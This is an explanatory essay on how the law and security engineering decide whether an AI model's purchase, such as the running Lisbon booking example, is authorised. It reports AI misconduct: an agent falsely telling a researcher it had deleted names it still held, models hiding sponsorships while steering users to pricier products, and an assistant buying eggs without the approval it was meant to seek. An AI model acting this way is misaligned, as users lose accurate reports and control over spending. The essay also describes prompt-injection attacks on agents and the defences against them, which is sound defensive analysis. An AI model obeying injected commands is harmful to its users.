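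Under the rules on consent, Ana must consent in the form agreed with her card issuer, so Ashurst warns that an agreement with a merchant or an AI company to let an agent use her card may not be enough. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that card payments do not routinely carry information about what the payer agreed to, so the issuer may also have no record of it.

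One possible solution is to treat the company behind the assistant as a payment initiation service, the kind of regulated firm that sends variable recurring payments. Grabowski and Costea think this could be the right label when software starts payments directly from a bank account, and the company would then need a licence. If one company runs the agent and another holds the payment credentials, they think the arrangement could often be closer to a digital wallet. Ana could therefore type the same request into two assistants and have different rules apply to her payment.

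Even the licensed route is awkward for open delegation. PSD2 forbids a payment initiation service from changing "the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction". This makes sense when a customer has chosen a £40 pair of shoes and the firm only sends the payment order. But Ana left her assistant to choose the payee and the amount, so it had no set transaction to preserve. It could comply if she confirmed each booking before payment, or perhaps if her request counted as consent to any booking that matched it.

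American law has a different gap. Its rules on preauthorised transfers cover only payments that recur at regular intervals. They do not apply to the fare for a single trip, so nobody has to give the customer ten days' notice of it. They would apply if an assistant signed her up for a monthly subscription paid from her bank account. Under the CFPB's commentary, only the consumer may authorise such a transfer; a merchant, for example, may not do so on her behalf. Whether an assistant's click satisfies that rule depends on whether the click counts as her own act.

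Ana's £560 booking also shows how little the existing refund right offers someone who delegates a purchase. Suppose the assistant paid by card, so that the payment arguably went "through a payee" and Article 76 applied. The first condition is met if Ana gave her permission when she typed "up to £600", because she named no exact amount, but not if the permission came at the checkout, where the assistant accepted a price of £560. She would fail the second condition either way, because someone who has set a ceiling of £600 can reasonably expect to pay £560. Article 76 also doesn't address her complaint that the flight lands after the opening session, because it covers only the size of the payment.

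## The view that software is a tool and its acts are the user's

The tool view treats the Lisbon booking as Ana's own act because she chose to use the assistant, told it what she wanted and stood to gain. By starting it, she adopted in advance whatever it did within its settings, much as someone who sets a sprinkler timer has watered the lawn even if she is asleep when the sprinkler comes on.

The view also protects outsiders. The airline received an order in Ana's name with valid payment details, and it could not see her request or know about the conference. If she could disown any purchase she had not looked at, she could keep the ticket if fares rose and cancel it if they fell. A company that sells through software could likewise keep the sales that turned out well for it and cancel the others.

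### From a ticket machine to insurance software

Courts worked out the rule for machines much simpler than Ana's assistant. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), an automatic machine issued Francis Thornton a ticket as he drove into a London car park. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, one of which excluded the owner's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was hurt in an accident when he came back for his car, and he sued. The England and Wales Court of Appeal held that the exclusion did not bind him.

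Lord Denning reasoned that a customer cannot negotiate with a ticket machine. In a passage that the legal research company Alexi reproduces, he observed that the customer may swear at the machine but is "committed beyond recall" once he puts his money in. The owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying or, in Thornton's case, by driving up to the entrance. The ticket therefore came too late to add a term. By switching on the machine, the owner had made a contract with a man it had never heard of, and it was bound by the offer as customers found it.

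In 2007 the English High Court applied the same reasoning in a tax case about software that linked insurance brokers with insurers. The tax authorities had ruled that the software could assess and accept risks on the insurers' behalf, but later decided that the supplier's services were not exempt from VAT, according to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007).

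The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020), which drew on the case when it decided the dispute over the Quoine trades, describes how the system worked. A broker typed in a customer's details, and the software compared them with criteria each insurer had set, calculated the available quotes and determined whether the risk was acceptable, without referring it back to the insurer. If the customer agreed to the price and terms, the software generated the policy. The High Court concluded that insurers had invited brokers to make contracts through the software and had undertaken to honour the resulting policies, even those they did not yet know about. An insurer that had set the software to accept drivers over 30 with clean records could not refuse a claim on the ground that no employee had looked at the policy.

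### The American statutes

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) contains a general version of the rule. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it for the American states, and nearly all of them have adopted it. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. Despite the name, this is not an agent in the older legal sense. The official comments describe it as a tool, and explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own.

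Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. In the drafters' examples, a purchase order is attributable to the buyer if she types her name on it, if an employee with authority types her name for her, or if her computer sends the order because she has programmed the computer to buy goods when it receives stock information within particular parameters.

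Suppose a café programs its computer to order 50 kg of coffee whenever stock falls below 20 kg. One night a faulty scale reads 2 kg when there are 200 kg on the shelf, and the computer sends an order. The order is attributable to the café even though nobody there wanted more coffee. The supplier saw only a normal order from a regular customer. The café may still be able to avoid being bound by it, because the law of mistake still applies and section 10 has separate rules for certain errors.

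If the café also argued that there was no contract because nobody there had agreed to anything that night, section 14 would defeat the argument. Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters comment that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". They wanted to remove an obstacle to electronic trade and left the rest of contract law as it was.

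Congress passed a similar federal rule in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so courts have to find one in other law.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

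The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its own version with AI in mind. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation and later published the text with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers both systems that always produce the same output from the same input and systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. According to the guide, AI systems pursue predefined objectives rather than simply performing predefined actions, a distinction close to that between an adaptive agent and a fixed instruction. The drafters still regard both kinds of system as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". They avoided the word "autonomous" and would not describe a system as making a "decision", in case readers inferred that it had a will.

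Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court would identify this person from the circumstances, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the Lisbon booking, the company behind the assistant controls most of how it works, but Ana deployed it for her trip and got the ticket, so she is much more likely to be that person. It does not matter that she was unaware of the individual steps, and a surprising outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. She keeps any claim she may have against the company.

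Attribution in this sense only links an output to a person rather than to the system. The drafters left liability to other law. They also considered a provision on how to establish a user's state of mind. One suggestion, which resembles the UETA comment about intention, was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. The drafters decided against the provision and left the matter to judges.

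Article 8, which is optional, gives users some protection against unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose the assistant had malfunctioned and bought Ana seats on nine flights to Lisbon, all leaving on the same morning with the same airline. She could not reasonably have expected that, and the airline should have realised that one passenger did not mean to take them all.

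Even if she could not reasonably have expected the assistant to choose the flight that misses the opening session, she would fail the second condition, because the airline had no reason to know that she was going to a conference. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8. The drafters doubted that most countries needed it, since existing rules on mistake already cover many unexpected results, but they kept it for countries that would find it useful.

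UNCITRAL (2026) is preparing to merge the Model Law with its earlier texts on electronic commerce. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for businesses that would rather settle these matters by contract. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of May.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

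Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their own software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The policy was on another page of the website, which the chatbot had linked to.

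In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

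Air Canada did not intend to offer refunds after travel, but it was still liable for the chatbot's statement. The case gives the tool view only partial support, however. Rivers decided it as negligent misrepresentation, which required finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. On a pure tool view, the statement would be the airline's own however thoroughly it had tested the software. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether an adaptive system should be treated differently from a scripted one. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed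 tools.

### Whether an adaptive agent is still a tool

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted UETA, assumed that an electronic agent could perform only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". In the same comment, it foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions. It expected that courts could read the definition of an electronic agent to take account of these abilities. It held the user responsible because programs lack volition, but it did not explain whether that would still be true of a program that could learn and change its own instructions.

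The café's order is easy to trace to the café because the owner chose the preset rule, and anyone who knew that rule and the scale's reading could have predicted the order. Ana has no comparable connection to the late flight. She set no rule about arrival times, and neither she nor the company behind the assistant could have predicted which flight it would pick. The café also both programmed and used its system, so it makes sense to look for its intention in the programming as well as the use. Ana only used the assistant, and the people who built it knew nothing about her conference. The UNCITRAL guide acknowledges this change, noting that earlier texts assumed the parties ran their own systems or had others run them on their behalf.

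A defender of the tool view can reply that software can be unpredictable without having a will. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two shares to buy is still the buyer, however the coin lands. But she knew both possible results and accepted either one before the toss. Ana had not thought about non-refundable fares or late arrivals, so it is a stretch to say that she accepted every itinerary under £600.

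The cases behind the tool rule do not help much here, because the ticket machine and the insurance software both followed fixed instructions. A JD Supra article on the Law Commission's advice about smart legal contracts, which software performs automatically, cites both cases as proof that English contract law can adapt to new technology. But it also reports the Commission's opinion that, with the technology of the time, such contracts were ill-suited to anything involving judgement, such as a duty to act reasonably.

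The tool view is easier to defend without the claim that software has no will of its own. The law already holds principals to the acts of human agents, who do have wills of their own, so attribution cannot depend on the agent lacking one. Ana chose to use the assistant and could have set tighter limits on it, while the airline could rely only on the order it received. Those are good reasons to treat the booking as hers, however the assistant arrived at it.

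They are not reasons for thinking that she intended it. The UETA comment that intention "flows from" programming and use means only that a contract can exist even if no human had it in mind when the machines made it, although the wording can make attribution and intention look like the same thing. For a contract to exist, it is enough that Ana meant to buy travel through the assistant, even if she did not mean to buy a seat on that particular flight. Knight Capital likewise owned millions of trades that nobody at the firm had wanted.

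The tool view also leaves little room for Ana's complaint that the assistant went beyond what she permitted. If the booking was her own act, she can complain that the tool was defective or blame herself for using it badly, but she cannot say that the booking was unauthorised. Yet her request had limits, and it makes sense to ask whether the booking fell within them, as a court would if she had sent a human assistant to buy the ticket.

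## The view that software acts like an agent with limited authority

On the agency view, the rules that courts use when one person acts for another also apply to the Lisbon booking. People have always had others buy, sell and hire for them without settling every detail, so judges have long had to decide how far a delegate's discretion extends. Under their rules, a principal cannot disown a purchase just because she did not foresee it, but she is not responsible for everything a delegate does in her name.

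Courts developed these rules for people, so suppose first that Ana gives her request to a human assistant, Ben, who makes the same booking.

### Whether Ben had actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, Ben's actual authority depends on what he reasonably believes Ana wishes when he buys the ticket. If he knows she would hate the flight, he has no authority to book it, even though her words allow it. He also has no authority if he sincerely but unreasonably thinks she would not mind missing the opening.

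Under Section 2.02, an agent's authority also covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for no more than $100. The postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. The agent may reasonably choose the courier if the post has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50.

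In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) consider a case with no spending limit. The principal says only that a document is urgent and must arrive by 9 a.m., and the agent chooses a $150 delivery service over others at $100 and $75. They think the agent probably had authority, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion is bound by its reasonable use, even if she later regrets giving it.

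Ben's acceptance of a non-refundable fare looks authorised on this approach, because cheap tickets are often non-refundable and someone allowed to buy a ticket normally has to accept its terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a roofing dispute in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on section 2.02. Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with the manufacturer's terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners, because permission to buy the shingles included permission to accept the terms of sale.

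The lawyer Neal Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects more disputes when software does the buying. For example, it might buy a non-refundable fare whose terms the user never reviewed. She may have authorised the software to choose a fare, but courts may have to decide whether she agreed to all its terms. He thinks she would have a better case than an ordinary online shopper that the terms were unfair, because she never visited the page where they appeared.

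Ben's choice of flight is harder to defend. Ana said that the trip was for the conference, and he could have looked up the programme. If a flight that arrived in time cost £590, he could hardly have believed that she wanted the late one. If the only flight that arrived in time cost £620, every option went against something she had said, and a sensible assistant would have phoned her. If no seats were left on any flight that arrived in time, the late flight was probably within his authority. Whether the ticket was authorised therefore depends on what else was on sale.

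Ben's authority can also end even if Ana says nothing. If the organisers cancel the conference and he hears about it before he books, he should realise that she no longer wants the trip, and under section 3.09 he loses his authority to buy it.

### What the airline could believe

The airline knows nothing about the opening session. Ben's purchase can still bind Ana through apparent authority, but section 2.03 requires the airline's belief in his authority to be reasonable and traceable to something she said or did, not just to his own assurances.

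In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott contrasts two American cases. In the first, from 2006, Albert Arillotta bought scrap railcars using an email address at the domain of a company called Recovery Express, and his cheque for nearly $116,000 bounced. The company had given him the address, but he held no position there. The court refused to make the company pay, reasoning that if an email address were enough to show authority, a night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

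In the second case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent hired them on the music industry's usual unconditional terms. The singers had no reason to suspect a limit that was unheard of in their trade, so the contracts bound the company.

If Ana had told the airline that Ben handled her travel, the Edison case suggests that she could not have relied on a private £600 cap after he paid £620. Simply giving him her card would give the airline weaker evidence of his authority, though stronger evidence than an email address would, because people usually hand over a card only when they want someone to pay with it.

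Apparent authority requires the airline to believe that someone is acting for someone else, but if the assistant fills in the checkout page in Ana's name, the airline will probably think that she did it herself. Section 2.05 may fill this gap. It makes a person liable if she intentionally or carelessly led an outsider to believe that a transaction was on her account, and the outsider justifiably relied on that belief to its detriment. Ana would find such a claim hard to resist, because she gave the assistant her name and card so that it could book for her.

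### Approving the booking afterwards

Ana can also authorise the booking after it is made. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act when she accepts it, by words or conduct, and the law then treats the act as though the agent had actual authority all along. If Ana reads the full itinerary and checks in for the flight, she has ratified the purchase.

The Restatement sets limits on ratification. Ana's acceptance does not bind her if she lacked material facts and did not realise it. If the assistant reports only "Lisbon booked, £560" and she replies "Great, thanks", she has not knowingly accepted a late arrival. She must accept or reject a transaction as a whole, so she cannot keep the outbound flight and reject the return flight on the same ticket. She also cannot wait to see what happens to fares, because ratification comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that holding the airline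 to the sale would be unfair.

Ratification is unnecessary on the tool view, because the booking is Ana's own act from the start. On the agency view, whether the booking counts as hers can depend on what she does when she learns about the late flight.

### Chopra and White's proposal

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should apply these rules directly to software, treating sufficiently capable programs as legal agents of the people who use them. They objected to the tool view because a program that negotiates or selects the terms of a deal does more than pass on its user's decision. It may settle on terms that the user would have refused if she had seen them.

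Under this proposal, a contract that the program made within its authority would bind the user, and information it acquired could count as hers, as with a human agent. A contract outside both its actual and its apparent authority would not bind her. Suppose a malfunctioning assistant bought Ana nine seats. A strict tool view would make her pay for them all unless the law of mistake or a special rule excused her. If the assistant were her legal agent, the airline would have to show that it had reasonably believed she wanted nine to hold her to the contract.

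Chopra and White did not think this required full legal personhood, which would let software hold rights and owe obligations of its own. The law gives companies that status because it is useful, whether or not companies resemble people. It could likewise give software the single capacity to act as an agent, to protect those who use or deal with it. But Chopra and White expected the case for full personhood to grow stronger as programs became more independent.

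In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom courts can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person. Chopra and White's more modest proposal has the same problem, since making Ana's assistant her agent would not give her anyone new to sue.

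The Restatement rules out the proposal as a description of current law, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. Its commentary classes a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In her view, agency law treats a program's unanticipated malfunction no differently from the failure of any other device. She rejects the comparison with an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for which his employer is not liable.

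An agent must also agree to the role, and Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to anything. Chopra and White were proposing a change in the law, so the current rule does not refute them. DeMott was also writing about programs that entered into transactions within constraints set by their code, whereas a fax machine does not choose whom to fax. Even if she is right that software cannot be an agent, a court could still borrow the rules on authority to judge whether Ana permitted the booking.

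### The developers behind the assistant

Ben takes his instructions from Ana, but her software assistant also reflects the choices of the company that trained its model and the company that turned the model into a booking service. *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) calls such developers "shadow principals". They have persistent and extensive influence over what the software does, much of it hidden, but not complete control. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) also applies the term to platforms and advertisers.

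Suppose the booking company earned a commission on the £560 flight, and the assistant passed over a £520 flight that would have arrived in time. If Ben had taken a secret commission from the airline, he would have breached his duty of loyalty. He could have taken a commission with Ana's consent, but only after telling her every fact likely to affect her decision. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

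Agency law has rules for agents with more than one principal. Two people can appoint the same agent together, and an agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each about the other. But these rules depend on being able to identify the principals. Cheong and colleagues argue that this is often impossible with AI agents, because trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what the software does. A developer builds the assistant's reasoning through training, whereas the airline could only try to persuade Ben.

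*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, considers who might fill each legal role. If a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent for a seat under $300, the software works for the airline and the traveller is a third party. If a literary agency uses software to pitch a novelist's book, the agency is the novelist's agent. The paper rejects the idea that the software is a subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must answer personally to the principal and software cannot.

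The company behind Ana's assistant might similarly be her agent, in which case she could sue it. But it would need to have agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. DeMott describes a case in which a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. The court found no agency between them because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published. Ana can tell her assistant where to book, but she has little say in how the company trains or configures it. The company's terms of service may also limit what she can recover. Lee proposes keeping the tools of agency law but reworking them to deal with shadow principals.

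### Software controls in place of duties

Even with only one developer, the assistant would have no wages, savings or reputation to lose. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law keeps human agents loyal by appealing to their self-interest, and that this cannot work on software. They also doubt that AI agents can keep a principal properly informed. They recount an incident in which an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them only from a memory file and still had them in its current session.

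Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems with AI agents, including hidden information and excessive discretion. But he warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Desai and Riedl reply that the threat of a lawsuit is not needed to control software if other systems can stop it. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. An assistant usually has to deal with shops and banks through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept requests only in a set form and can refuse them. In one of their examples, a historian asks for a rare book without naming a maximum price, and the assistant tries to buy a copy that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million. The card company declines the payment. A bank can also alert the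 customer to a purchase, whereas a human agent might keep quiet about it.

A $24 million book is an easy case, because almost any card limit would block it. Ana's £560 fare was under her ceiling, and neither the airline nor her bank had any reason to refuse it. Desai and Riedl accept that smaller mistakes get through. They mention a journalist whose OpenAI assistant bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking him, although it was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. They suggest an assistant should explain its understanding of a request before it does anything irreversible. If Ana's assistant had done so, she could have learned about the late arrival in time to object.

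Desai and Riedl also accept that these controls do little to keep an agent loyal to its user. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models ranked a developer's instructions above a user's. In one example, a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant steers the customer back to the shop's own range. Desai and Riedl say that an AI agent built this way would legally be working for the shop. They want developers to train models to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they are acting for, but Ana has no easy way to check whether a developer has done so.

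### What survives without a delegate who can be sued

Most of the law of authority does not depend on whether the agent has anything to lose. Apparent authority depends on what Ana did and what the airline reasonably believed, and ratification depends on what she knew and did after the purchase. Courts could apply similar rules to a purchase by software without deciding whether software has a mind.

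The test for actual authority would need to change, because it depends partly on what the agent believed. A court could drop that part and ask what a reasonable person, given Ana's request and the information available to the assistant, would have thought she wanted. On this test, the late flight was unauthorised if the assistant could have found one that arrived in time for under £600.

The remedies against a human agent are not available against software. If Ben exceeds his authority, the airline can claim against him when Ana is not bound, and Ana can claim against him when apparent authority binds her. With software, the loss stays with Ana or the airline unless one of them can recover it from a company behind the assistant. Software also cannot owe the duties of loyalty and care, which only a person or company can owe. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing such duties by statute among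 the companies involved, as American law does for investment advisers and the firms that trade and hold their clients' assets.

The test of reasonableness also takes time to apply. A court could compare the flights that were on sale, read the conference programme and hear evidence about how Ana usually travels. But a payment system has to accept or refuse the purchase within seconds, usually without any of that information.

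## The view that authorisation is an explicit grant a machine can check

Security engineers start from the constraint that a system that must decide in seconds can only compare a request with limits somebody has already recorded. On this view, an act is authorised if and only if it falls within those limits, whatever the user was hoping for. Supporters of this view also hold that the software that carries out the act must not be the software that enforces the limits.

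An instruction to always ask before paying, like a budget typed into the conversation, protects Ana only while the model follows it. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) warns that an attacker can override such an instruction, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in material the agent will read, such as a hotel's web page. Muruaga cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%.

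The limits also have to be set before the assistant acts. If the assistant could widen its own permission while it shopped, anyone able to influence the assistant could widen it too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes information that helps an agent decide from information that gives it authority. The assistant can learn from an airline's website that a seat costs £620, but nothing on the website can raise Ana's ceiling.

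### Least privilege, tokens and scopes

Saltzer and Schroeder published the principle of least privilege in 1975 as one of eight design principles for computer protection. According to *User-Centered Security*, it has since become standard in the security literature. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a check on every attempted access, not only the first. Ana's assistant needs to search for flights and pay a travel company, but not to read her medical letters or send money to her friends. If it lacks those extra powers, neither a mistake nor an attacker can make it use them.

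Websites often apply this principle through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing her password. Ibrahim and Li (2026) describe the process in *Overlaying Governance*: the user consents, a server issues an access token, and the application presents the token when it requests access. The token has a duration and a set of scopes, which state the kinds of access the user approved. A calendar application might have a scope for reading appointments but none for deleting them.

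Nobody can adjust a token's contents to new circumstances once the server has issued it, and Ibrahim and Li note that an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope. Agents also hand work to other agents. For this the usual rule is attenuation, under which a delegate may pass on less power than it holds but never more. Muruaga writes a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When two scopes meet in a delegation, the result is

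S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When one software agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes, and is bound by every prohibition that appears in either. For example, Ana's assistant may pay airlines and hotels, and it calls on a booking agent whose role covers paying airlines and car hire companies. The booking agent may then pay only airlines.

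Spending limits need an extra rule, because agents that each stay within the assistant's limit can exceed it together. For example, the assistant could give one agent £600 for flights and another £600 for hotels, allowing them to spend £1,200 between them. In Muruaga's design, a system outside the agents keeps a running total, and each new delegate's count starts at the amount the chain has already spent.

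### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions and still do something that nobody meant to allow. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and kept it in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output.

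The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. It stored them in SYSX, so it had permission to write to files there. According to a summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, the company's billing information was in the same directory, and one customer told the compiler to write the debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

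UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* trace the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write to the customer's files and the administrator's permission to write to the company's. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and a file name does not show whose permission the compiler should use.

The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it, and a program cannot forge one. With capabilities, the customer would have had to hand over a reference to a file they could write to. Nobody could have handed over the billing file without already having access to it.

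Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. Whoever writes a hotel's web page has no authority over Ana's money, but her assistant does, and hidden text on the page can direct the assistant to use that authority.

### Choosing an object as a way of permitting its use

According to GNU's *Confused Deputy*, the confused deputy problem can arise when designation (saying which object to use) is separate from authorisation. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposed that systems should infer authorisation from the user's acts of designation. For example, when a user picks a photograph in a file menu, she shows which file she wants the program to open. The system can then give the program access to that photograph alone, without asking her another question or granting blanket permission to read her disk.

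An explicit grant works well for closed delegation. If Ana had picked a flight herself, her choice could have authorised the assistant to buy that seat at that price and nothing else. But she asked for a trip, and the assistant picked the flight. If the assistant's choice counted as proof of her permission, the assistant would set the limits of its own authority, so somebody has to describe in advance what it may choose.

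### Ana's request as a grant

Here is one way to write the Lisbon request so that a machine could check it. Suppose the assistant made the booking on 20 April.

| Limit | What the grant allows | What the assistant did | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of payee | Airlines, railways and hotels | Paid an airline | Yes |
| Amount | At most £600 in total | Spent £560 | Yes |
| Travel dates | Arrive in Lisbon on 11 or 12 May, leave on 14 or 15 May | Booked arrival on 12 May and departure on 14 May | Yes |
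| Expiry | No purchases after 30 April | Bought on 20 April | Yes |
| Sub-delegation | One further agent, which may not delegate again | Used no other agent | Yes |

The booking passes every check, so on this view Ana authorised it. The grant doesn't mention refunds or arrival time. She could easily have added "arrive by 9 a.m. on 12 May", which a machine could compare with the itinerary, but she would have had to think of that condition, along with overnight layovers, distant airports and anything else that would spoil the trip. Extra conditions can also cause problems, since a ban on non-refundable fares might rule out every flight under £600.

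The grant would also block the £620 flight that arrives in time, even if she would have preferred it. Supporters of this view accept that drawback because if the software could exceed the ceiling whenever it was given a good reason, someone could get it to overspend by lying convincingly.

### Why a declared intent cannot widen a permission

Muruaga's system checks each action against a declaration of the user's purpose as well as against her permissions. Before a session starts, the user or the organisation declares what the task is, which resources and types of action it involves, and what is off limits. For instance, Ana's assistant might have permission to pay any travel company, while her declaration for this task covers only airlines and hotels.

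Muruaga proves that if a declared intent Ψ and a permission S satisfy R(Ψ) ⊆ R(S) and A(Ψ) ⊆ A(S), where R gives the resources and A the types of action each covers, then the permission admits every action that the declaration admits. The condition holds because the system rejects any declaration that mentions a resource or type of action outside the permission. The declaration can therefore remove options, as it removes car hire here, but cannot add any. This result follows from how the system vets declarations, so it would hold whatever the user actually intended.

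The system forbids certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and emailing someone outside the company, even when each is permitted alone. A declaration can lift such a ban by explicitly authorising both actions, but it must be made before the session and the agent cannot change it. The proof does not rule out these exceptions because it covers only resources and types of action.

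In agency law, by contrast, Ana's purpose could widen Ben's authority as well as narrow it. Under Muruaga's rule, purpose can only narrow a permission. If it could also widen one, an attacker would just need to persuade the model that a forbidden payment would help Ana get to Lisbon.

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's chosen action after the agent's first legitimate step, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Attacks that sent out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated records or bookings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. With the system, 18 of 609 attempts succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker's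 action was of the same type as the user's own task, such as adding a calendar entry during a task that already involved writing data.

On the same benchmark, the protection lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest setting, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. It also depends on someone writing the right rules. In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks meant to do harm directly got through, because they needed only a single permitted action.

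Ana's flight was also a single permitted action, though no attacker was involved. Muruaga writes that the system is not meant to handle such cases, since it does not determine "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for agents, shops and payment companies that applies a version of the explicit grant to shopping. The first version supported only purchases made with the user present, according to the original AP2 roadmap. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made in the user's absence. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing the work.

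AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. All checks must therefore run in conventional code, even if a company uses a language model for its other communications.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each can be closed, applying to one finished basket, or open, setting limits within which the agent may put a basket together. These terms correspond closely to closed and open delegation.

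| Mandate | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Not needed | User | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Not needed | User | Credential provider, card network where there is one, and merchant's payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User | Agent | Credential provider, card network where there is one, and merchant's payment processor |

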